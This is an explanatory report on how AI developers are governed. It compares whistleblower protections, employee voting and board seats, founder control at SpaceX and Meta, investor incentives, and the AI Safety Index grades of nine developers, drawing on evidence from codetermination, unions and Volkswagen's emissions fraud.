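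Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so this provision would not cover an employee whose only objection was to a lawful Pentagon contract.

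The employee may tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists and outside groups such as METR. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors do not see reports that accuse them.

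An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This makes it easier to challenge a false justification. A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues. The rule would have helped the dismissed OpenAI staff only if they had made a report that the Act protects.

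SB 53 also makes some unsafe shortcuts illegal. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, or pay up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. If the framework requires a test and an executive skips it, a covered employee can report the breach. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

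Federal protection for AI whistleblowers is still only a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their role, when they report security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Someone who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

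Another federal proposal might weaken California's law. A draft bill that two House members released in June 2026 would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Whether the suspension would cover employee protections would depend on the bill's final wording and probably on the courts.

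### Speaking out, leaving and voting

The four tests from the start of the comparison between control groups apply to these methods too.

| Test | Speaking out | Leaving | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it favour caution? | Yes, if the person who speaks is worried about safety | Yes in public, but the company loses a cautious employee | Only if a majority wants caution |
| Is it well informed? | Often, though confidentiality limits what the person can reveal | At first, but the person's knowledge soon goes out of date | Only if voters see the test results |
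| Can it change the decision? | Only by persuading managers, the public or the authorities | Only if many people leave or the company badly needs the person | Yes, if the legal right covers the decision in time |
| Does it survive retaliation? | Sometimes, because legal protection is narrow | The company can no longer dismiss the person, but unvested stock is gone | A secret ballot protects voters, but investors may change the rules |

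A great advantage of speaking out over voting is that a single well-informed person can do it. If 30 testers at a company of 5,000 believe a model is dangerous, they can warn the Attorney General without persuading anyone else. In a ballot, they would have 0.6% of the votes. If most of their colleagues trusted management or wanted the share price to rise, the vote could even help an executive justify the release by showing that the staff had approved it.

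A vote is more useful when most of the staff are worried and management will not listen. Petitions have let Google's employees show how many of them object, but management could carry on regardless. A binding vote would force management to respond, but only if workers' voting rights covered the decision in question. A right to halt work by vote could cover it.

Employees could also combine these methods. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to give a staff-elected director the same anonymous safety reports as the rest of the board, unless a report accused that director. The director could then question the chief executive without exposing the person who made the report. But quarterly delivery would often be too slow, because a company could test and release a model between reports.

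## What is the record of companies that workers own or help to govern?

Employees have long had votes or board seats in companies outside AI, from plywood mills to carmakers. How they used that power depended a good deal on who bore the risk. A company can endanger its own workers, its own money, or outsiders who neither work for it nor own any of it. An unsafe AI model would mostly harm outsiders, so evidence about them matters most, but most researchers have studied wages, profits and worker injuries instead.

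### Accidents at work

Workers who control a company have a reason to make it safe for themselves. Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, compared ten worker cooperatives with four conventional companies in the plywood industry of the Pacific Northwest. The cooperatives had worse accident records. Grunberg's explanation was that the cooperatives tended to report too many accidents and the conventional companies too few. If that is right, we can't tell from the figures which mills were more dangerous, and 14 companies would be too few to settle the question anyway.

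Comparing the safety records of AI developers would raise the same problem. A developer whose staff felt free to report faults would have a longer list of incidents than one whose staff kept quiet, even if the first developer's models were safer.

A much larger American dataset suggests the opposite of Grunberg's raw figures. The Institute for the Study of Employee Ownership and Profit Sharing (2024) used injury reports that nearly 250,000 workplaces have to file each year. Workplaces with an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) tended to have fewer incidents, whatever their industry or size, and injuries fell about two years after a workplace adopted one. The institute calls this evidence preliminary. Private companies don't have to let plan members elect directors, so the improvement may come from owning stock rather than voting.

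From 1991, Finland gave staff at companies with at least 150 employees a right to board representation. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compared companies above and below that size before and after the change, and found at most small improvements in health, job security and pay. Interviews and surveys suggested that the representatives mostly passed information between staff and management and gained little power.

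None of this carries over well to AI, where the person who votes for more testing is rarely the person in danger.

### Financial risk in American companies

People who live on wages value a stable employer, so economists expect them to vote for caution with the company's money. Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck (2005) tested this on American listed companies in *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance*. In the 1995 voting documents of 2,165 companies, they found 277 whose employees owned at least 5% of the shares. They excluded 22 where managers voted the employees' shares, and 29 where employees had passed 5% only after 1990, because companies often hand out stock during a financial crisis. They compared the remaining 226, where employees held 13% of the shares on average, with the 1,888 companies below the 5% threshold.

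| Average for 1995–2001 | Employees vote at least 5% | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Net investment, as a share of existing plant and equipment | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Research spending, as a share of assets | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Variation in return on assets (standard deviation) | 3.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Yearly growth in sales, after inflation | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Yearly growth in staff | 4.9% | 9.8% |
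| Tobin's q | 1.02 | 1.43 |

Tobin's q compares a company's stock market value with the book value of its assets. A low figure suggests investors expect little growth.

Some of these gaps reflect other differences between the two groups, such as size and industry. After controlling for these differences, debt, past performance and other large shareholders, Faleye and colleagues still found that a 5% employee stake was associated with investment 2.6 points lower and a q 0.23 lower. They call the difference in q a 23% reduction, but 0.23 is only about 16% of the comparison companies' average. The result for variation in profits, their measure of risk-taking, came from companies with ESOPs and was not statistically significant at companies where staff had acquired their shares in other ways.

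It is less clear whether the votes caused the caution. Companies have given staff stock to fend off takeovers, or in return for pay cuts, as United Airlines did. The companies with large employee stakes already had a much lower q in the late 1980s, at 0.91 against 1.49. The calculations adjust for this, but slow-growing companies may end up with more employee shareholders for other, unrecorded reasons.

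Employees have sometimes used their power to block decisions. In 1995 United dropped a plan to buy the airline USAir because United's employees opposed it, and in 1998 a union at Marriott joined other investors to defeat a proposal for two classes of stock. Having even a few directors on the board can give workers influence. Faleye and colleagues quote interviews by the labour scholar Robert McKersie in which a director nominated by a union said that a board's habit of deciding unanimously gave such directors far more influence than expected.

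Workers' reason for caution, protecting their future wages, probably disappears at a fast-growing AI developer. Members of American employee stock ownership plans held about $45,000 each in their employers' stock in 2002. For someone with that much stock, a $50,000 salary and 15 years left to work, the stock is only 6% of the combined value of stock and expected wages, so there is good reason to protect the salary. For an AI engineer who has $5 million in stock, earns $500,000 a year and plans to stay for four years, stock is 71% of the total. That gives the engineer good reason to push up the share price. The theory that predicts caution among workers at a steel mill therefore predicts that workers at Anthropic would think more like investors.

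Steady profits are also a poor measure of safety. A company can earn the same amount every year from a product that slowly poisons its customers, and it would look cautious by these figures.

A related finding may be more applicable to AI developers. *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions* links large employee voting rights to managers who are harder to remove and can make acquisitions that lose shareholders money. Employees' support depends on how well the managers treat them. A chief executive who was generous with stock could probably count on similar loyalty, and could use it to survive a dispute over safety as easily as one over a takeover.

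### Employee directors in Europe

A 1994 reform in Germany created a natural experiment on worker board seats. Stock corporations founded before August 10 of that year had to keep giving employees one-third of the seats on the supervisory board, while those founded later were exempt unless they grew past 500 employees. Companies founded a few months apart should otherwise be much alike, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the seats. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared such companies, and used limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, as a check.

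*Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer's (2026) summary of their research, reports that employee directors had no effect on wages, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 4%. Investment did not suffer either. Companies with employee directors had, if anything, slightly more capital for their size, although some economists had long predicted that staff would use their seats to drain money from the business and so deter investors. In Finland, the effects on productivity and survival were small but mostly positive. A comparison of ten major reforms across 14 European democracies found no significant change in wages or economic growth, though the margins of error were wide.

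This research gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the American study, because a company's incorporation date determined whether it had employee directors. It does not directly contradict the American study, since German employee directors don't need to own stock and the German companies were not recovering from takeover fights.

Jäger and Schoefer suggest three reasons why so little changed. Employee directors are almost always in the minority, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and sectoral wage agreements and labour law already deal with many of the problems the directors might raise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* adds that employee directors often defer to the shareholders' side because workers benefit when the company does well.

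For an AI developer, the first and last of these reasons are the troubling ones. Two staff directors on a board of seven could lose every vote, and if they held a lot of stock, they might not want to oppose the other directors. The German and Finnish results weaken the argument that investors would abandon any company with employee directors. But those results concern mature businesses with moderate capital needs, where employees never had a majority, so they do not show how investors would treat a developer that needed billions of dollars a year and answered to its staff.

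Employee directors watch managers closely when staff stand to lose. Gleason, Kieback and colleagues (2021) studied German companies that altered their operations to make profits look better, for instance by cutting research or producing more than they could sell. Employee directors reduced the practice when it led to wage cuts or lost jobs, but not when it increased the payroll or made jobs more secure. They also generally improved the monitoring of tax planning, but blocked aggressive tax schemes when jobs might move abroad.

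That is the most discouraging European finding for anyone who hopes staff votes would prevent unsafe shortcuts, because a rushed release that lifts the share price resembles the kind of manipulation that employee directors did not stop. The comparison is loose, since making the accounts look better rarely hurts anyone physically, and a director might object to a dangerous model for reasons unrelated to pay.

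### Harm to people outside the company

Most of the direct evidence on how workers' power affects outsiders comes from studies of American trade unions. Unions do not normally elect directors, so these studies are about workers' power in general rather than voting control. They compare factories where, for example, 51% of the staff chose a union with factories where 49% did. Such factories should otherwise be similar, so the comparison separates the effect of the union from whatever made the staff want one.

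Heitz, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The power of the people*, used this method on large listed companies from 2002 to 2021. They combined 148 indicators of social and environmental conduct into ten scores, four about the treatment of employees and six about everyone else. After a narrow union win, the employee scores improved and the other six got worse. In their most cautious estimates, the yearly change in the diversity score was 16.7% higher and the yearly change in the emissions score was 5.7% lower. Among physical outcomes, injuries to workers fell and emissions of some toxic gases rose.

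The two interests can collide, as they did at Marriott. The hotel chain encouraged guests to skip daily cleaning to help the environment, which cut housekeepers' hours. When 8,300 of them went on strike in 2018, they demanded an end to the scheme. As far as anyone knows, they were not indifferent to the environment, but the scheme protected it at their expense.

In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Schauf and Schoonjans (2022) examined a more dangerous version of that conflict. A factory that produces toxic waste can release it into the air, ground or water, or its workers can recycle, burn or treat it. Any of these three methods protects the neighbours but exposes the workers. For comparison, refuse and recycling collectors die at work at ten times the average rate. The study matched 605 union elections with American factories' reports on each toxic chemical.

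In the three years after a narrow union win, the yearly change in waste treated on site was 59 percentage points lower than after a narrow loss. On-site releases fell by about 12% a year where the union had lost and rose by about 3% where it had won. Schauf and Schoonjans advise caution about the size of the 59-point difference, which applies only to very close elections. Total releases, including waste sent elsewhere, also seemed to rise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

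But unionised factories also had fewer catastrophic releases, meaning fires, explosions and large leaks that put employees in serious danger, and the drop in treatment was greatest for the less toxic chemicals. Powerful workers apparently reduced the accidents that would have hurt them too, while cutting back on precautions that mainly protected other people.

The study most relevant to unsafe releases is about product recalls. In *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures*, Kini, Shen and colleagues (2022) found that unionised companies recalled faulty products more often, and that recalls became more frequent after unions narrowly won workplace elections. They think unions raised costs and so left less money for quality, and they found some weaker evidence that unions hurt morale and resisted new technology. But recalls are an imperfect sign of danger, because someone has to notice the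 fault and admit it. Unionised workers may find it easier to speak up, which would raise the number of recalls without making the products worse.

It matters for AI whether workers caused these harms by wanting different things or by costing more. Kini and colleagues emphasise cost, and Heitz and colleagues found that some of the effects were stronger at companies short of money. Schauf and Schoonjans tested the same explanation and rejected it for toxic waste. If cost is the main reason, a developer with tens of billions of dollars in the bank should be able to both pay its staff well and test its models, but money will not help if the reason is workers' preferences.

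These effect sizes do not apply to AI. Safety testers do not breathe in fumes, and a longer test only takes up an engineer's time and perhaps lowers the share price. The general pattern is more useful. Workers with more power resisted precautions that they paid for and others benefited from, and workers at an AI developer would pay through lost stock value.

### Employee representatives and pollution

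European research on employee representatives is more encouraging. In *Board-level codetermination*, Scholz and Vitols (2019) found that German companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to set targets for reducing pollution. These companies were no more likely to take symbolic steps such as joining the United Nations Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of good conduct, which makes it harder to dismiss the targets as public relations. But companies may miss their targets, and those with strong employee representation may differ from the rest in other ways.

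Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, compared cases to find which combinations of conditions accompanied reductions in environmental impact, and supplemented the comparison with interviews. Strong employee voice was a key factor at German companies that reduced their impact. Staff representatives had used their legal powers for environmental aims in several ways, so the effect was not automatic.

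In *Green Investments and Worker Voice*, Bisi, Landini and Rinaldi (2025) studied nearly 2,000 companies in Emilia-Romagna, Italy. Those with employee representation were more likely to invest in preventing pollution, saving water and limiting climate change. The link was stronger where staff were younger and better educated, perhaps because such workers cared more about the environment or knew more about how to help. AI developers also employ many young, highly educated people. But few of the Italian workers would have lost a fortune if their employer had made these investments six months earlier or later.

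The best evidence of cause and effect comes from France, where laws in 2013 and 2015 required large companies to appoint employee directors. *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) used the staggered introduction of these laws to compare companies before and after. Employee directors made companies significantly more likely to tie executives' pay to social or environmental goals, especially if they sat on the committee that set the pay. The study also found that such pay terms improved companies' conduct.

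An AI developer could easily copy this. A staff director on the pay committee could push to tie part of the chief executive's bonus to completed safety tests, without having to win a vote against a release. It would be hard to choose a goal that the executive could not meet on paper while the model remained unsafe, and the French results do not show whether employee directors are good at choosing such goals.

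The American and European findings may both be right. American unions usually negotiate factory by factory with managers who would prefer not to have them, while European representatives sit on boards or councils with lasting access to information. The researchers also measured different things. Most of the European results are about investments, targets and pay terms, whereas the American ones include chemicals that left the factory. A company could set a target and still miss it. The comparison does rule out the claim that workers with power always protect the public, or that they always harm it.

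### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that could deceive emissions tests, according to The Local's *'Dieselgate' probe widened to include VW chairman* (2016). The fraud resembles an unsafe shortcut more closely than anything in the statistical studies, because Volkswagen avoided the work of making the engines clean enough, hid this from regulators, and exposed the public to the exhaust.

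Volkswagen's employees had unusual power. *Supervisory Board*, from the company's 2020 annual report, describes a board of 20 members, ten of whom the employees elect. The state of Lower Saxony may appoint two of the other ten as long as it holds at least 15% of the ordinary shares. Under these rules, the employees and the state together had 12 seats and could outvote everyone else. Volkswagen's main factory and headquarters are in Lower Saxony, so the state had its own reasons to protect jobs. The Porsche and Piëch families held the controlling stake in the company.

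No one has shown that the employee members of Volkswagen's supervisory board knew about the fraud before it became public in September 2015. The Irish Times relayed a German newspaper's claim that the entire board, which would include its ten employee members, was told that month. Ferdinand Piëch, a former head of the company, later alleged that board members had learned of the cheating earlier than they admitted. Peard (2017), in *'Dieselgate' fallout leads to score-settling at Volkswagen*, reports that the members he accused each rejected the claim, and that an internal investigation had found nothing to support it. Both the internal investigation and Piëch's accusation, which he made during a family feud, are weak evidence of what those members knew.

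There is more reason to question the employee members' independence than their honesty. NDTV (2016) described the board as including veterans close to management, among them representatives of labour, the families and the state. From autumn 2016, prosecutors investigated whether managers had overpaid the head of the works council, who also sat on the supervisory board. According to Volkswagen's *Conflicts of interest*, he left the room whenever the board discussed the matter. The inquiry had no direct connection to the diesel fraud, but it illustrates a risk for any staff director whose salary depends on the managers they supervise.

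In September 2019, prosecutors charged the chief executive and the chairman over the scandal. Hetzner (2019), in *Facing Criminal Charges Over Dieselgate, Volkswagen’s Indicted Executive Team Stays*, reported that the supervisory board decided unanimously to keep both. The employees' representatives must therefore have agreed. They may have had good reasons, since a charge is not a conviction and the case later ended without one.

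Codetermination cannot explain the fraud on its own, because every German company of Volkswagen's size must give employees half the board seats. Volkswagen's concentrated ownership is more unusual, and a board dominated by a few families and a friendly state government may have been reluctant to ask awkward questions. Yet the families also had the most money to lose if regulators discovered the cheating. We cannot tell from one company which of these factors mattered more.

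A simpler explanation is that every group with a seat on the board benefited from selling diesel cars. The families received dividends, the employees kept their jobs, and the state kept a large employer. People who breathed the exhaust had no representative, unless the state's two members chose to speak for them. Employee directors added a second group with an interest in sales, and they would do the same at an AI developer whose staff owned valuable stock.

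The other problem was that few Volkswagen employees knew about the fraud. Some certainly did, because someone had to write the software, but a vote among hundreds of thousands of colleagues could not have stopped something that only a few people understood and kept secret. Almost the same problem applies to AI developers. If a handful of engineers tampered with a safety test, neither a staff-elected board nor a company-wide vote would help until one of them spoke up.

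### Huawei's virtual shares

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company that also develops AI chips and the Pangu family of AI models, says that its employees own it. The registered owners of its parent company are the founder, Ren Zhengfei, with about 1%, and the company's trade union committee, with the rest. Huawei lets selected employees buy "virtual shares", which entitle them to part of each year's profits but are not registered shares. Employees who leave normally have to sell their virtual shares back to the company, though some long-serving staff may keep them when they retire.

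Employees who hold the virtual shares also elect a commission of representatives, with one vote per share, and the commission elects the board. Ren can veto certain major decisions.

In 2019 the economist Christopher Balding and the law professor Donald Clarke argued that Huawei's virtual shares gave employees a share of the profits but not ownership. An employee with virtual shares has a contract with the company, cannot sell the shares to an outsider, and has no legal claim on the parent company's assets. The legal owner is the union committee, and Chinese unions answer to higher union bodies that the Communist Party leads. Balding and Clarke reasoned that if Huawei's committee works like other Chinese unions, the state might effectively own the company. Huawei replied that the committee played no part in running the business and existed only to hold the shares, because Chinese law limits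 how many shareholders such a company may register.

Balding and Clarke have the better argument about ownership, but people can have some control over a company without owning it. If a staff association held a special voting share, its members would also own nothing, but they could still help choose directors. The test of control at Huawei is whether employees could elect a board that Ren and the senior managers opposed. That would be difficult even if every election were free and secret, because one vote per share favours senior staff, employees elect the board only through representatives, and Ren, the founder, can veto some results.

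Huawei's staff also have different incentives from Anthropic's or OpenAI's. They cannot sell their shares to excited investors after a successful launch, so a rushed release pays them only if it raises Huawei's profits. AI is only one of Huawei's many businesses, as it is at Google and Meta. A developer that wanted patient staff might copy the virtual shares and leave out the veto.

The rules alone do not show whether Huawei's structure has made its AI safer. To show that it has, a researcher would need to find a model that the elected representatives delayed, or a manager who ordered more tests because the representatives might object. The same standard applies to every company that claims that its workers control it.

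## Do investor-controlled and founder-controlled developers take more shortcuts?

Investors and founders control most AI developers, so the case for worker voting control depends partly on how well they avoid unsafe shortcuts. Investors can hurry a release without voting, though they also have reasons to want care. Founders with extra votes can ignore impatient investors, but nobody can overrule a reckless founder.

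### How investors press a company

Staged funding can put a developer under pressure to release its next model before its money runs out. Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash, spends $1.5 billion a month and expects to raise more once its next model is out. Its money lasts eight months. If it plans to release the model after six, it has enough for two more months of testing, but a third could leave it unable to pay for computing. The chief executive knows this and may take a shortcut without any investor asking for one.

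Director elections work more slowly. At a listed company with ordinary shares, a fund that thinks the managers are too cautious can nominate its own board candidates, and managers may speed up just to avoid that contest.

Suppliers of computing capacity may be able to influence a developer without holding votes. Anthropic planned to give its strategic partners shares with minimal voting rights, according to The Straits Times, yet Whitehead thinks that Amazon and Google, its main backers, hold ultimate authority together with the founders. Developers often reserve capacity long in advance and must pay for it whether or not a new model is earning revenue, so each month of delay adds to their costs. A supplier that also owns stock can relax those payment terms or insist on them.

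When a developer's share price falls, it has to give up more of the company to raise the same amount of money. A developer worth $100 billion that sells $10 billion of new shares gives up 9.1% of the company. If a delay first cuts its value to $80 billion, it gives up 11.1%. The fall also reduces the value of employees' stock. A worker-controlled developer would face both effects too, for as long as it needed outside money.

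### Why investors might want care

An accident can cost investors money through lawsuits. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues, warned Meta's stockholders before a trial over children's safety that the company would have to pay any damages from its own funds. But stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a developer worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, its investors would bear at most a tenth of it. Liability therefore gives investors good reason to avoid moderate accidents, but much less reason, relative to the harm, to avoid catastrophes. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, since insurers could charge more to developers that take shortcuts, but few insurers could cover $500 billion.

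Customers may also leave a company with a bad reputation. But they have to know which company is careless, and most of the relevant evidence is confidential. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale technological risks, grades AI developers partly to create this kind of pressure, because it thinks competition may reward profit over safety.

Investors that hold small stakes in companies across the market, such as pension funds and index funds, would also lose money on their other shares if an AI accident damaged the whole economy. Suppose, as in the model of an employee's vote, that an early release has a 98% chance of raising the developer's value by 10% and a 2% chance of halving it. Suppose also that the developer is worth $1 trillion and all other listed companies together are worth $60 trillion.

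| Investor | Expected gain across the shares it owns, if it owned all of them | Fall in other shares after an accident that would reverse its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Owns only the developer | $88 billion | No fall would |
| Owns every company in proportion | $88 billion | 7.3% |
| Owns every company, and four-fifths of the developer's gain comes from its rivals | $9.6 billion | 0.8% |

The third row gives the strongest argument for diversified owners. When one developer beats another to market, much of its gain is the other's loss, so a fund that owns both gains little from the race. An employee or founder with all their wealth in one developer doesn't have this reason to hold back.

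The protection is still crude. A fall of 0.8% in $60 trillion of shares is $480 billion, so a fund manager who cared only about returns could support a release that risked killing hundreds of people, as long as it barely affected the economy as a whole. Fund managers also earn small fees and have thousands of companies to watch. They may have had even less influence than usual at SpaceX. Whitehead points out that a new Nasdaq rule lets a large company join the exchange's main index after 15 trading days, which obliges index funds to buy its stock almost immediately, however badly it treats stockholders.

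### Bostrom's case for broad ownership

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a version of investor control in which companies developing AGI sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including the governments of the host country's rivals. The host government, probably that of the United States, would set safety rules and could block a product it considered unsafe, but would promise not to seize the companies.

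Advanced AI could change stockholders' lives in ways unrelated to dividends, so Bostrom expects their other interests to influence an AGI company more than they would an ordinary one. A foreign government with a stake in the leading company would also have somewhat less reason to race against it. A company can also rely on existing property and corporate law, whereas an international AI agency might take years or decades to build.

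Bostrom compares this model mainly with a project run by the American government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. On a standard measure of inequality, where 1 means that one person has everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96 and worldwide stock ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Worldwide stock ownership is therefore only slightly more equal, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence.

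Broad ownership does not guarantee broad control either. In Bostrom's illustration, each ordinary share has one vote, while each share in a special class, which could include founders' shares, has 1,000. If founders held 1% of the company's stock as special shares and the public held the rest as ordinary shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both votes and profits to be spread widely, but a founder who already has control has little reason to agree.

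Critics also object that the plan would reward founders and early investors who they believe have made the world less safe. Selling new shares to the whole world would also bring in more money for faster development. A government could limit the rewards by taxing very large gains, and buyers could limit the new funding by purchasing existing shares, since that money goes to the previous owner.

Bostrom himself raises the largest difficulty. If AI advances very quickly, regulators will fall behind, and the outcome will depend more and more on the values and competence of the people in key positions. Open investment then protects the public only if investors choose good people, and stockholders with a few votes each have little reason to find out who those people are.

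### Founder control at SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX estimated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Elon Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after its stock market listing that summer. Most of these votes come from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board on their own, so Musk would keep control of the board even if ordinary stockholders outvoted him in the general ballot.

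Investors objected before the listing. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) complained that Class B's right to elect directors would last as long as a single share of the class existed. The council wanted the extra votes to expire within seven years unless every class of stockholders agreed to extend them. Other fund overseers objected in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that only Class B holders can dismiss Musk, so he would have to vote for his own removal.

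Stockholders who cannot vote a founder out can normally sue or make a proposal at the annual meeting, but both are difficult at SpaceX. The company's rules let stockholders sue on its behalf only if they together own at least 3% of the stock. That stake is worth $45 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* gave as a minimum before the listing. Making a proposal requires the same 3% stake, and the proposer must also seek support from holders of 67% of the votes. This requires asking Musk, because all other stockholders together hold less than 18%.

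Nobody can remove Musk from SpaceX, and he has described the danger of such control himself. In July 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he wanted enough influence to steer the carmaker but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

Similar shares give Mark Zuckerberg more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to a stockholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. ICCR noted in April 2026 that Meta lists its founder's control among the risks of buying its ordinary shares.

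Founder control can make a company safer. Zuckerberg or Musk could order six more months of testing and stay in charge even if the share price fell by a quarter. An executive who answers to impatient investors might lose their job for that. Anthropic's seven founders gave a similar reason for taking 50.1% of the votes on key matters, saying it would protect the company's mission from market forces.

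Founders may or may not want to use that freedom. By the formula for an employee's vote, a founder with $100 billion in one developer's stock would oppose the early release only if they counted an accident as a personal loss of at least $440 billion. But another billion dollars would hardly change that founder's life, so the desire to win, or a sincere belief that the danger is small, probably matters more than money.

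The deeper problem with founder control is that it makes companies less predictable. Suppose there are five developers, and each founder or director has a 20% chance of being reckless. If one founder controls each developer, the chance that at least one of the five developers is reckless is 67%. If each developer instead has five independent directors who decide by majority, that chance falls to 26%. A single reckless developer can endanger everyone by releasing a dangerous model, and a careful developer cannot prevent the release.

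The result reverses if most people in the industry are reckless. If 60% are reckless, a single founder would be careful 40% of the time, and a majority of five directors only 32% of the time. Someone who thinks most of the industry is reckless might therefore prefer to take a chance on individual founders. The calculation also assumes that directors think for themselves, which is doubtful if the founder picks them. Having many employees vote would reduce the variation further, but the outcome would still follow whatever most of them believed.

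### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They thought a single company should not control such powerful technology, and one of their ideas was a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks without agreeing, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group.

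DeepMind failed to win legal independence from Google, even though Google badly wanted to keep its world-famous researchers. Its founders had given up their strongest bargaining position when they sold the company. DeepMind's staff would face the same problem if they asked for votes today. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares appoints its directors, so employees would keep seats on DeepMind's board only as long as Google allowed, unless Google committed to those seats by contract or in its own charter.

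The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent, also hold extra votes, although they no longer run it day to day. DeepMind therefore belongs to a founder-controlled company, but its projects have to compete with the rest of a very large business for money and computing capacity. Being part of that business can reduce the pressure on any one release, since Google can pay its bills from advertising, but it also means that people with little involvement in safety testing can set the launch date.

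### Would Meta's investors have been more careful?

In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle a lawsuit in which American states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the known risks. Meta denies the allegations. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) put the cost at up to $17 billion over ten years, while *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) put it at about $18 billion. The agreement, which needed a judge's approval, also requires an independent auditor, as well as a two-hour daily limit and a night-time block for users under 18 unless a parent lifts them.

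The Straits Times presented the settlement as a lesson in what can happen when a powerful founder ignores investors, because Meta had for years resisted activist stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. The votes at Meta's 2026 meeting are evidence against blaming founder control. The newsletter post *Meta AGM Results* recalculated them without Zuckerberg's shares, assuming he had voted against every stockholder proposal.

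| Proposal | Support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Oversight of how Meta uses data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Child safety and executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal for equal votes. The child safety proposal would have failed without them, because nearly nine-tenths of the other votes also opposed it. Investors wanted more power over Meta, but few of them used their votes to press for children's safety, even though the case was heading for trial.

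Some may have cared about children but disliked using executives' pay to protect them. Others may have thought the board was already dealing with the matter. A proposal for a specific protection, such as the time limits Meta later accepted, would be a stronger test. Still, this is the best available evidence of how large investors vote when a company's product might harm outsiders, and it gives little support to the theory that diversified owners insist on care.

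The states got Meta to accept the new rules almost three years after filing the lawsuit. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Meta is also large enough to afford even $17 billion spread over ten years, so its investors may not regret their votes.

### How do the developers compare?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most convenient comparison. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The overall score is the average of the scores for six areas, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

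| Developer | Who controlled it | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission trust, founders and investors | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders have extra votes | 2.01 | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | Founder | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Listed company with founders and outside investors | 0.88 | F | D− | D |
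| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, a listed company | 0.87 | F | D− | D |
| xAI | Founder, through SpaceX | 0.65 | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Founder | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | Founders and private investors | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The two developers with mission guardians ranked highest, and three founder-controlled developers did much worse. xAI is the clearest example for the view that founder control is to blame. The panel found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and large gaps in its tests for dangerous abilities. xAI had written down risk thresholds but had no procedure for deciding about release if one was crossed.

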